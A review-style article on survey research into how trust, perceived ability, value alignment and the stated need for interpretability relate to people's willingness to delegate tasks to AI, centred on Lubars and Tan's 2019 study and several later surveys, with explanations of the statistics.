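# Trust, Interpretability and the Willingness to Delegate Tasks to AI

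## What trust, delegation and interpretability mean

In surveys, people's willingness to let an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a task correlates most strongly with how much they trust it, and hardly at all with how much they say they need to understand it.

Engineers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues examined the question for air navigation and traffic control. Much of that work concerned which of the two could do a given job better. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) instead asked online workers in the United States how much of a job they would want an AI to do. The workers' answers appear to conflict with a belief common in AI research, that people will hand work to a system once they can see why it does what it does. Whether there is a conflict depends on what "trust",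 "delegate" and "understand" mean, and researchers use each word in several ways.

### Trust

Lubars and Tan took their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be any machine or human that acts on the person's behalf. Somebody who can verify every step, or who loses nothing if the agent fails, does not need trust in this sense.

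Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other scholars define it as an expectation or a state of being at risk. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition Lee and See call the most widely used, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See base their definition on a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about an agent shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. They argue that equating trust with the intention or the behaviour confuses its effects with those of other factors, such as workload or self-confidence (a person's belief in their own ability to do the task).

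Defining trust as an attitude matters for the survey finding because asking people how much of a task they would give to an AI measures something close to an intention. If trust meant willingness to delegate, the two would be linked almost by definition. When trust is treated as an attitude, the link could have turned out not to exist, although one would expect it because attitudes and intentions are closely related.

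People can trust an agent on three grounds, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliably and competently the agent does its job, now and in the past. Process is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the person can make sense of them. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether their intention favours the person who uses it. Someone choosing a human travel agent might consider the trips she has arranged before, how she compares fares, or whether an airline pays her a commission. People also use one ground to judge another, inferring sound methods from a good record or predicting results from what they know of the methods. In Lee and See's account, trust tends to be robust when it rests on several grounds and can be fragile when it rests on only one.

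Lubars and Tan turned each ground for trust into a single questionnaire item. Performance became perceived ability, a person's belief that the AI can do the task reliably, which may differ from the AI's measured performance. Purpose became value alignment, the belief that the AI will protect one's interests and act on one's values. Process became interpretability alone, which leaves out the consistency and openness that Lee and See also include.

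Lee and See allow for two views of how understanding relates to trust. They expect operators to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand, provided the algorithms also seem capable of doing the job. But they also write that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Trust can therefore be based on understanding or substitute for it. If people mostly use trust as a substitute, it is less surprising that their wish to understand is so weakly related to their wish to delegate.

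### Reliance, delegation and advice adoption

Reliance is observable behaviour in which a person acts on or through an AI. A woman may trust an AI assistant that has booked a dozen trips for her without a mistake, yet book this week's train herself because that takes less time than typing out what she wants. Lee and See note that operators may not rely on automation they trust because they lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Her colleague may think the same assistant is careless about connections but use it anyway, because their employer has closed the travel desk and reimburses only bookings made through the assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. On a questionnaire, she would report more trust than he would, although he used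 the assistant this week and she did not. Reported trust can therefore differ from behaviour even when everybody answers honestly.

Reliance covers two kinds of decision, advice adoption and delegation, which differ in what the person can see when deciding. In advice adoption, the person sees the AI's output before accepting or rejecting it. For example, an assistant proposes the 7.40 flight with a change in Frankfurt for 210 euros, and the traveller decides whether to take it. Raees and Papangelis describe the experimental version, the judge-advisor system, in which a human judge receives advice from an AI and makes the decision. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI that then acts, usually before the person has seen its output. The traveller might ask the assistant to book any flight that reaches Vienna by noon on Thursday for under 300 euros, and learn which one it chose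 when the confirmation arrives. When she delegates, she has no itinerary to evaluate and no explanation of the assistant's choice, so she has to judge the assistant itself.

Survey researchers often ask about something broader than either. Delegability is how much AI involvement people say they would prefer for a given task, and Lubars and Tan measured it on a scale of four steps:

| Step | Who does what | Nearest term |
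|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works alone | No reliance |
| 2 | The person leads and the AI offers recommendations or help | Advice adoption |
| 3 | The AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation | A mixture |
| 4 | The AI decides and acts alone once it has the task | Delegation |

A person who moves from the lowest step to the next has asked for suggestions without delegating anything. A factor that correlates with delegability therefore correlates with wanting more AI involvement, with full delegation as the extreme case.

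People can rely on an AI too much, by following it when it is wrong (overreliance), or too little, by not following it when it is right (underreliance). Lee and See give an example of each from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits. Lee and See propose calibration as the standard, meaning that a person's trust should match what the system can do. By that standard, an increase in trust or delegation is good only if the system's abilities justify it.

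### Interpretability, explanations and the stated need to understand

According to the systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), AI researchers generally treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, while software engineers seem to prefer "understandability". Writers may use any of these terms to mean a property of a model, a message on a screen or an opinion given in a questionnaire.

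Interpretability in the strict sense is how far a person can understand why an AI produced its output. It depends on how the model works and on what the person knows. Anyone who can follow a flow chart can understand a decision tree that sorts loan applications by income and then by debt. But when a deep neural network computes its output using millions of numerical weights, even the people who trained it can't follow why it produced that result.

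An explanation is information that a user receives as the reason for an AI's output, whether or not it is accurate. It might be a set of highlighted words, a list of factors or a plain English sentence. In its 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) treated the model and the explanation as separate engineering problems. One team might build a model that is simple enough to read. Another might leave an opaque model unchanged, probe it from outside and infer an approximate account of its behaviour. DARPA also suggested that story generation could help to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible explanation can be false, so users may receive explanations and still not understand the system.

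The need for interpretability, as Lubars and Tan measured it, is a person's statement that they must understand the AI's reasons in order to trust it on a task. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that understanding the AI agent's reasons "is important for me to trust the AI agent on this task". They were not shown an explanation or asked whether they understood one. Two respondents may both strongly agree, though one would delegate after hearing good reasons and the other would refuse whatever the reasons were. The weak association between stated need and delegability therefore leaves open how a more interpretable model, or a better explanation, would affect either person's willingness to delegate.

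### Why researchers expected explanations to build trust

DARPA's programme shows the reasoning behind the expectation. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of the steps could serve as an explanation. Machine learning then gave better results with models that were much harder to read, and DARPA's planners thought this opacity would limit the new systems' usefulness. An intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm prone to false alarms has to decide which ones to pursue, and without reasons she has little basis for choosing. The programme started in May 2017, with eleven teams developing systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how explanations were meant to help a user reach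 the point where she could tell the system, "I know when to trust you". An explanation adds to her mental model, which is her picture of how the system works and where it fails. A more accurate picture may help her do her task better, and her trust, appropriate or not, develops from both the picture and the results.

DARPA wanted calibrated trust, so by its reasoning an explanation that reveals a bad basis for a decision should lower trust. Many later researchers simply assumed that explanations raise trust. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) calls this assumption the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a name it takes from Kastner and colleagues, and reports that tests of it have given mixed results. One of the supporting results comes from *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), in which average trust in loan-approval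 systems was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. These are ratings of trust, though, and a person can rate a system highly without delegating anything to it.

### How to read the statistics

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in step). In the version of Lubars and Tan's survey that asked about giving a task to somebody else, perceived ability and delegability correlated at 0.593. Squaring that figure gives about 0.35, so differences in perceived ability statistically account for roughly 35% of the variation in delegability. That is a strong link for single questionnaire items, but many respondents could still think the AI able and want little AI involvement.

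"Hardly at all" means that any link was too weak for the survey to detect, which does not prove that the true correlation is zero. Researchers call a correlation statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. With about 500 answers, as in each version of this survey, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.09 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test (a calculation from the sample size). Lubars and Tan ran 25 tests, so about one would probably pass by chance even if no real links existed. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold here to roughly 0.14.

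A regression coefficient shows how much higher the outcome is, on average, when one factor is a unit higher and the other factors in the analysis stay the same. For example, if the coefficient for trust on delegability is 0.4 (an invented figure), and two people have the same age and experience with AI, the one who scores a point higher on trust will on average score 0.4 points higher on delegability. The coefficient's size depends on the units, so one from a five-point scale is not comparable with one from a hundred-point scale unless the researcher has standardised both. It also depends on which other factors are in the analysis. If people who think an AI is capable also tend to think it means well, the two beliefs partly explain the same answers, and either may look weaker than it would alone.

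Studies use odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether somebody delegated. The odds are the number who did divided by the number who did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 trusting people delegate and 30 of 100 distrustful people do. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, among the trusting and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, among the distrustful. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Trusting people are twice as likely to delegate (60% against 30%), not 3.5 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when very few people delegate, but the gap grows as delegation becomes common. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups.

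None of these figures establishes causation. Trust may lead people to delegate, but they may also delegate for convenience and then come to trust the system because it worked. A general liking for new technology could increase both trust and delegation. Lubars and Tan could not rule this out because each respondent answered questions about only one task, so they could not see whether some people favoured AI regardless of the task. Regression can control for such a liking only if researchers have measured it. To learn whether explanations change what people delegate, researchers have to randomly assign who sees one and then observe what each group delegates.

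## The 2019 survey that linked trust to delegation

Lubars and Tan used a survey to look for beliefs about a task that correlated with wanting an AI to do more of it. They presented the results in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and called the work the first empirical study of how different factors relate to these preferences.

### Four factors and a hundred tasks

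The two researchers sorted the possible reasons for delegating into four factors. Motivation covers whether a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable. Difficulty covers the social skill, creativity, effort and expertise the task requires, and the respondent's confidence that a human can do it. Risk covers whether somebody has to answer for mistakes, how likely an unpredictable situation is to make the task fail, and how much harm a failure would do. Trust covers perceived ability, value alignment and interpretability, the three components taken from Lee and See.

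Lubars and Tan expected people to hand over more of the tasks they found difficult and fewer of those they cared about. They also expected greater trust to be associated with more delegation, and risk to affect how much trust mattered.

To test this, they needed tasks that people would judge very differently. They collected 389 candidates: 96 from papers at AI conferences, 102 from descriptions of occupations, 76 from media coverage of AI and 115 from daily life. They then cut the list to 100, keeping at least seven in each of eight categories, such as health, business and art. The final list includes brushing one's teeth, walking the dog, diagnosing cancer, setting tariffs on Chinese goods, deciding whether to launch airstrikes and breaking up with a romantic partner.

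The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They had to live in the United States and have completed at least 200 jobs, with 99% of them accepted. Each received 80 cents for about five minutes' work and considered one task, which the researchers had picked at random. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements about the task on a five-point scale, then chose one of the four levels of AI involvement, from "human only" to "AI only". Two of the statements were attention checks that told respondents which answer to tick.

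Half of the respondents received a personal version, which asked how much AI assistance they would want if they did the task themselves. The other half received an expert version, which asked what they would want if they had somebody else do it. For many tasks, such as diagnosing depression, only the second question makes much sense for most people. The expert version left out motivation. Its respondents were the same kind of online workers, not experts, and they compared an AI with "a qualified human person". Lubars and Tan collected 500 responses to each version, five per task. They discarded eight responses in which every component had the same rating, leaving 495 personal and 497 expert responses.

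### What went with wanting more AI

Few people wanted to hand a task over completely. Lubars and Tan report that 8.3% of respondents chose "AI only", 18.4% chose "human only" and 73.3% chose one of two shared arrangements. In both versions, the most common choice was for the human to lead and the AI to assist. When the researchers averaged the answers for each task on a scale from 1 to 4, none of the 100 tasks reached 3.5, their threshold for an overall preference for full automation. The correlations below therefore mostly reflect differences between people who wanted no AI and people who wanted it to assist or to lead under supervision.

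The table gives the correlation of each component with delegability. An asterisk marks a correlation that was significant at the 5% level but not after the Bonferroni correction. "None" means the correlation was not significant even before the correction.

| Factor | Component | Personal version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Perceived ability | 0.520 | 0.593 |
| Trust | Value alignment | 0.481 | 0.522 |
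| Trust | Interpretability (stated need) | None | None |
| Difficulty | Social skills required | −0.303 | −0.294 |
| Difficulty | Creativity required | −0.223 | −0.290 |
| Difficulty | Confidence in human ability | None | −0.160 |
| Difficulty | Effort required | None | −0.124* |
| Difficulty | Expertise required | None | −0.120* |
| Risk | Uncertainty | None | −0.135* |
| Risk | Accountability | None | −0.123* |
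| Risk | Impact of failure | None | −0.106* |
| Motivation | Utility | −0.126* | Not asked |
| Motivation | Intrinsic motivation | −0.104* | Not asked |
| Motivation | Goals | None | Not asked |

Perceived ability accounts for about 27% of the variation in delegability in the personal version and 35% in the expert version, based on the squared correlations. Value alignment accounts for 23% and 27%. The shares for ability and value alignment can't be added together, because respondents who thought the AI able also tended to think it would act in their interest (the two ratings correlated at 0.70 in the personal version).

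In the expert version, for example, respondents rated an AI's ability to plan medical treatment at 3.6 out of 5 for flu, 3.0 for depression and 2.4 for cancer. Delegability also fell, from 2.4 to 2.0 to 1.6 on the four-point scale. Even though respondents rated an AI's ability to diagnose cancer at only 2.4, their average answer was that the human should lead and the AI assist.

The prediction about difficulty was largely wrong. Respondents wanted less AI for tasks that take social skill or creativity, and tended to doubt an AI's ability to do them. Lubars and Tan suggest that measuring such features of a task directly might work as well as asking people how much they trust the machine. In the expert version, however, people who had less confidence in a qualified human wanted more AI.

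The evidence for links with risk and motivation was weaker than the first draft of Lubars and Tan's paper had implied. A reviewer asked whether they had corrected for the number of tests, and thought the correlations quite low, "even for the significant findings". They had not, and when they did, the links with risk and motivation were no longer significant, while those with perceived ability and value alignment remained far above the threshold.

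Ratings of two personal tasks suggest that delegation depends on more than trust. Respondents rated an AI about equally able to read bedtime stories to their child and to schedule a business meeting with several coworkers (3.2 and 3.6), and thought that failure would matter less with the stories. Yet they rated delegability at 1.8 for the stories and 3.0 for the meeting. Lubars and Tan attribute the gap to motivation, since respondents rated the stories at 4.8 for being fun, interesting or meaningful and the meeting at 2.6. Each average comes from only about five people, so it would shift by 0.2 if one person changed their rating by one point. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the role of motivation, though it illustrates how motivation might affect delegation.

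### How small the interpretability correlation must be

Lubars and Tan give no number for interpretability and report only that it was not significant, but one can work out how large it could have been. A correlation *r* from *n* responses passes the 5% test when

*r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

is greater than about 1.96 or less than about −1.96. With 495 or 497 responses, the threshold is 0.088 in either direction. Interpretability failed this test in both versions before any correction. Its correlation with delegability among these respondents therefore lay between about −0.09 and 0.09, and it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their answers. Perceived ability accounted for more than 30 times as much.

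The correlation could be somewhat larger among all Americans on Mechanical Turk than in this sample. If the sample correlation was 0.088, just under the limit, a 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.17, which corresponds to 3% of the variation. A strong link between the stated need to understand and delegability is therefore very unlikely in this population, though a weak one is possible.

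### What the interpretability question measured

Lubars and Tan's framework describes interpretability as the AI agent's "ability to explain itself", but their questionnaire measures something different. The statements about perceived ability and value alignment both begin "I trust the AI agent's", so a respondent who agrees is reporting trust she already has. The interpretability statement covers only what she would require before trusting the AI ("explanations are necessary"), so her answer does not reveal whether she expects an AI to explain itself. A correlation near zero for this statement is therefore little evidence about interpretability as the framework describes it.

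The instructions told respondents to think of the AI agent as "a computer, machine, robot, or some other form of automation", but did not name a product or maker or give a record of accuracy. A statement more like the other two would have been "I understand how the AI agent would go about this task". Agreement with that statement might have risen with delegability, but Lubars and Tan did not include it.

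The answers suggest that the need for interpretability does not belong with the other two measures of trust. In the personal version, it had almost no correlation with perceived ability (−0.03) and a slightly negative one with value alignment (−0.17). The second figure implies that people who wanted reasons were a little less inclined to believe the AI would protect their interests, which is the opposite of Lubars and Tan's interpretation that the need is "perhaps higher when machine is perceived as benign".

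If that is right, the wish for reasons may partly express wariness, and the survey could have missed a real link with delegation. If people who want reasons delegate less only because they are less sure of the AI's values, the expected correlation between the need for reasons and delegability is −0.17 × 0.481, or about −0.08, which is slightly too weak for a survey of 495 people to detect.

The need for interpretability correlated most strongly with risk. In the personal version of the survey, it also correlated with valuing the task and wanting to learn it. Risk correlated weakly, if at all, with delegability, as the table shows. Lubars and Tan conclude that people ask for more interpretability on risky and important tasks, but that this need "may not be tied to their willingness to delegate".

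The averages for 11 tasks in the expert version, all of them medical, judicial or hiring decisions, show how loosely the need to understand an AI can be connected to delegability. Hiring new employees and explaining a depression diagnosis to a patient both scored 4.4 out of 5 for the need to understand, yet delegability was 2.2 for hiring and 1.6 for the explanation. Explaining a cancer diagnosis had the lowest need to understand of the 11 tasks, 2.6, and also the lowest delegability, 1.4. Perhaps some respondents were so unwilling to let an AI break that news that they did not care about its reasons. Such respondents would weaken any link between wanting an AI's reasons and delegating less.

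The correlation might also be weak because almost everybody agreed that explanations matter, leaving too little variation in the answers for a correlation with anything. The averages for the 11 tasks do lean towards agreement, with an overall mean of about 3.7, but they run from 2.6 to 4.4, slightly wider than the range for perceived ability on the same tasks (2.2 to 3.8). Under the usual formula for restricted range, bunching near the top of the scale would have to shrink the spread of answers to about a sixth of its normal size to reduce a correlation from 0.5 to 0.09. That is hard to reconcile with averages that differ by nearly two points, though bunching may still have weakened the correlation somewhat. The proper test would use the individual answers, which Lubars and Tan released through *Task Delegability Survey Results*, because averages of five people can hide a lot of variation.

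The clustering of delegability answers around the middle is a less promising explanation. Nearly three-quarters of respondents chose one of the two middle levels, but that would weaken the correlations for all the components, and the correlation for perceived ability was still 0.593.

### Doubts about the trust correlations

One of Lubars and Tan's reviewers worried that people could mistake the statement "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task" for a question about whether to delegate it. If some did, the correlation between trust and delegation would partly reflect people answering the same question twice. Lubars and Tan replied that the correlation, about 0.5, was lower than they would expect if people had confused the two. They also cited the bedtime story task, for which respondents thought the AI was reasonably capable but still wanted little AI involvement.

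That is a good reason to doubt that everybody confused the questions, but some people may have. Two one-line ratings seldom agree perfectly even when they measure the same thing, so a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is compatible with a fair amount of confusion. The larger question is how far trust and perceived ability overlap, and a single survey with one statement about each cannot settle it.

The same reviewer asked who respondents imagined had built the AI. A patient who imagines that Google built a diagnostic system may rate its values differently from one who imagines that doctors did. The researchers replied that people bring the same hidden assumptions to current discussions of AI, and that they wanted to study public preferences with those assumptions included. This is reasonable for a study of public opinion, but it means that two people who gave the same rating for value alignment may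 have had quite different systems in mind.

Question order may also have strengthened the trust correlations. Every respondent answered in the same order, starting with social skills and creativity and ending with the three trust statements, directly before choosing a level of AI involvement. Respondents who had just said they trusted the AI may have felt some pressure to choose a level consistent with that answer. Order alone cannot have produced the result, because the interpretability statement came between the two trust statements with strong correlations, and its own correlation was close to zero. The researchers thought the fixed order had probably made people consider aspects of the task they would otherwise have missed. They also feared that random ordering would add too much variability with only five respondents per task.

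Those five respondents often disagreed. Lubars and Tan measured agreement on delegability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.063 in the personal version and 0.174 in the expert version. House cleaning and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious personal tasks. The researchers interpret the lower agreement in the personal version as a natural result of asking people what they want for themselves.

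By a rough calculation, more than half of the trust correlation comes from people who judged the same task differently, rather than from people trusting AI with some tasks more than others. Alpha is roughly the share of variation in delegability that comes from the task itself, which is about 6% in the personal version. Even if ratings of the AI's ability depended only on the task, differences between tasks could account for at most about 0.25 (the square root of 0.063) of the correlation of 0.520. Some people may have had different opinions about the particular task, and others may have liked or disliked AI in general. Because each person rated only one task, the data cannot separate these two explanations.

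Respondents in the survey only imagined delegating a task to an AI, so they had nothing to lose if the AI failed. Lubars and Tan warn that by making the decision so abstract and measuring so few factors, they were "potentially overstating the importance of trust". They note that they left out trust in particular companies and the actual performance of people and machines. Cost and convenience could also matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use a real system.

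The sample was also narrow. Lubars and Tan report that 557 of the 992 respondents were 35 or younger and only 14 were over 65. All of them earned money online, and most rated their computer skills as average or better. The researchers found no significant difference in delegability between people with different levels of computer skill, but they did not ask what respondents knew about AI. They caution that the results may not hold for the US population or for people with different cultural expectations.

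The respondents also answered more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when most of them had probably never used a general-purpose AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change with the technology. The correlations could still stay the same if people came to delegate more, because they depend on the differences between respondents, which don't change if everyone's answers rise by the same amount.

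## Later surveys of what people would delegate

Since Lubars and Tan's 2019 survey, researchers have surveyed postgraduates, office workers, regular chatbot users and the public in 35 countries. When they compared trust with other factors, trust was usually the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Only one of the later surveys described here reused the statement about interpretability, so there is much less evidence for the 2019 finding on interpretability than for the one on trust.

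### The same questions put to researchers

In *Task Delegability to AI* (2022), Cvetkovic and Bittner gave Lubars and Tan's questionnaire to 93 people, most of them doctoral or master's students. They kept the statements and the four levels of AI involvement but replaced the 100 tasks with 14 from academic research, such as reviewing literature, preparing data collection and supervising undergraduates. Participants rated only the tasks they had done themselves, giving 533 ratings in all.

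Respondents chose full automation in 10.1% of ratings and no AI in 15.4%, close to the 2019 figures. They split the rest almost equally between letting the AI lead and leading themselves. On the four-point scale, the average was 1.6 for supervising undergraduates and 3.2 for coding and verifying data.

Cvetkovic and Bittner used a regression to predict these choices from trust, motivation, difficulty and risk together. Trust had a standardised coefficient of 0.652, so a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher wanted about 0.65 standard deviations more AI involvement, if the other three factors were the same. The coefficients for motivation, difficulty and risk were −0.113, −0.081 and −0.071, and none was significant. The four factors explained 46% of the variation. Among the individual statements, the one about the AI's ability was the best predictor, with a coefficient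 of 0.654. However, weak links can easily go undetected in a sample of 93 people, where a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level. The links with risk in 2019 were weaker than that.

The two researchers also used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the three statements about trust reflect one attitude. This method checks whether answers rise and fall together as they would if a single attitude produced them. A statement's loading, which is usually at most 1, shows how closely its answers follow that attitude. Ability and value alignment both had loadings above 0.85. The need for interpretability was the only statement in the model whose loading was not significant. This result agrees with the 2019 survey and has the same weakness, because the statement measured what people require, not what they understand.

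The factor analysis is fairly weak evidence. Cvetkovic and Bittner cite a minimum of 100 to 150 participants, or ten per statement, which would have meant 140. Their first model, with all four factors, fitted the answers acceptably. They then dropped risk, social skills and creativity, and counted enjoyment of the task towards trust. The revised model fitted almost perfectly, but they tested it on the same answers they had used to revise it, so it needs confirmation from another sample. The reason for treating enjoyment of a task as part of trusting a machine to do it is also unclear.

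### Trust among other considerations

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States between April and July 2026 about AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on a person's behalf, such as finding a flight and booking it. Each respondent evaluated nine of 45 scenarios, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

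These respondents knew far more about AI than the 2019 respondents could have. All of them had used it, 88% said they were at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and just over half used a language model every day. The results may not apply to people who avoid AI.

For each scenario, respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it "could do this task for you completely". They chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of evaluations and "none" in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, desired automation averaged 2.4 for travel and 1.5 for mental health.

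The researchers' main regression used generalised estimating equations, which account for the similarity of answers from the same person. It covered the 2,366 evaluations with no missing data, which came from 263 respondents. The last column of the table shows each coefficient multiplied by four, the distance from the lowest to the highest answer on a five-point scale. Prior use was a yes-or-no question, so its coefficient already covers the full distance.

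| Predictor | Coefficient | Lowest to highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 | 1.89 |
| Wanting the AI to lead a human-AI team | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Having used AI for this task | 0.164 | 0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 | 0.30 |
| Fear that life would be less fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.31 |
| Concern about privacy | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.01 |

Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.473 points more desired automation (95% confidence interval 0.420 to 0.526). A second model, which treated the five answer options as ordered steps instead of equally spaced numbers, gave an odds ratio of 3.03, meaning that each additional point of trust was associated with roughly triple the odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

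The gap between trust and the next strongest predictor, wanting the AI to lead, is hard to interpret. Wanting the AI to lead is very close to wanting it to do the task, so it is more like a second measure of the outcome than a possible cause. Including it probably lowered the coefficient for trust, since people who trust an AI are also likely to let it lead.

Concern about personal data was highest for mental health and personal finance, but it had no association with desired automation after controlling for the other factors, including trust. Privacy could still matter if people who worry about their data trust the agent less for that reason, because its effect would then appear in the regression as an effect of trust.

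Respondents with more trust were also more likely to say they would pay something for a one-off automated service, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.45 for each extra point of trust. Among those who would pay, expected savings predicted how much, but trust did not.

Wheeler and colleagues did not include interpretability as a predictor in their model, or capability as a predictor separate from trust. Respondents rated how far they trusted an AI agent to complete the task, and some may have judged only its competence. The survey extends the finding about trust to agents and experienced users, but it can't show that understanding matters less than trust.

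### Differences between people and between tasks

Some later surveys offer evidence on whether the link with trust reflects more than a general liking for AI, a question Lubars and Tan had to leave open. Cvetkovic and Bittner's main result is mostly about differences between people. The test statistic they report for their regression fits about 92 observations, which suggests that they analysed each participant's average instead of the 533 separate ratings. If so, postgraduates who trusted AI more on average across their tasks also wanted more of it on average, as a general liking for AI would predict.

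In a separate analysis, the type of task alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in desired AI involvement, but only 3% after the researchers controlled for trust, motivation, difficulty and risk. Of these, trust had the largest association. Participants' preference for AI in some research tasks over others was therefore closely related to how much they trusted it.

The differences among people who do the same job are much larger. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own work, using wording very similar to what Wheeler and colleagues later used. After the researchers allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation in how much automation workers wanted, so a task's average score is a poor guide to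 what any one worker wants. The comparable share in the personal version of the 2019 survey was about 6%.

General enthusiasm for AI does not seem to fully explain the link between trust and desired automation. Wheeler and colleagues controlled for people's overall attitude to AI, how much they said they knew about it and how often they used it. None of these was significantly associated with desired automation, while trust in the agent for the particular task was. But the coefficient for trust still combines differences between people with differences among each person's nine answers.

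*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) separates the two. Its 56 participants used an AI to help answer questions about videos. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a higher level of intended delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). A fixed liking for AI cannot explain this, because the study compared each person's ratings with their own average. However, participants rated their trust after seeing the AI's answer, so a good answer could have raised both trust and intended delegation.

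People's willingness to delegate may also reflect a readiness to trust that has little to do with AI. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they would let an AI act as their companion, mental health adviser or doctor, or as their child's teacher. The strongest predictor for all four roles was how far they trusted information they saw online, measured by a single question.

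Trust in online information was the strongest psychological predictor of willingness to delegate. This is unsurprising, because the others were optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness, and none of them concerned AI either. But it did predict willingness, even though the measure did not mention a particular system, its abilities or its reasons. After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for these predictors, national averages still differed by nearly 30 percentage points, which is a reason for caution about results from American samples.

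The order of the four roles is less informative than it looks. Respondents were most willing to accept an AI companion, but the statement described one that would "support me in day-to-day tasks", so some may have pictured an ordinary digital assistant.

### What people mention without a prompt

Wheeler and colleagues let respondents describe in their own words how they would like the AI to perform a task. Of the 2,156 answers they could classify, only 3.3% asked for transparency or grounding, while 17.2% asked for reliability, accuracy or safety. Not all of the 3.3% asked for reasons, because the category also includes requests for sources and for confirmation that an action took place. One respondent wanted page numbers and a link to the passage an AI had used in a document, but wanted only proof of cancellation from an agent that cancels subscriptions.

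People readily agree on a questionnaire that explanations are important, as Lubars and Tan's respondents did, but few ask for an explanation when they write their own instructions for an AI. The two results are compatible, because agreeing with a statement takes little effort, whereas an unprompted request suggests that the person was already thinking about explanations.

But the open answers have a serious gap, because respondents who wanted no AI for a task did not receive the question. The 3.3% therefore excludes anyone who refused because they could not understand how an agent would reach its decisions. Those who did receive the question were asked to describe how the AI should work, and they may not have thought to list what they would need in order to trust it.

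In interviews at the start of Shao and colleagues' survey, workers described how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of that group, 45.0% lacked trust in AI's accuracy, capability or reliability (about one in eight of all participants), 23.0% feared that it would replace them, and 16.3% said it lacked human qualities. These workers may not all have opposed automating particular tasks, because the researchers grouped them by the concerns they voiced and not by their ratings. The distrust they described was mainly doubt about AI's performance. Difficulty in understanding AI was not among the three most prominent concerns.

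### Motives that compete with trust

Workers may not want to hand over a task even when an AI can do it. Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts to rate how well current agents could perform the 844 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.17 between those ratings and how much automation workers wanted. Workers' enjoyment of a task (−0.28) and their fear of losing their job (−0.22) correlated more strongly with their wishes, and both were associated with wanting less automation.

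Those figures do not show that enjoyment matters more than trust, because expert ratings are a poor substitute for trust. A worker may doubt a system that experts rate highly, or believe exaggerated claims about one that experts rate less highly. Workers were also asked to consider enjoyment and job security just before they rated how much they wanted automation, which may have strengthened both links. Question order may have had a similar effect on the link with trust in 2019.

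Still, the differences between tasks suggest that competence is not the only issue. Tax preparers gave scheduling client appointments a score of 5.0 out of 5 for automation, while editors gave writing articles and other text 1.6. In arts, design and media, workers leaned towards automation for only 17.1% of tasks, compared with 46.1% across all sectors. One art director welcomed help with the tedious parts of the workflow but ruled out "content creation". Among workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, the most common reason was to free time for more valuable work (69.4%).

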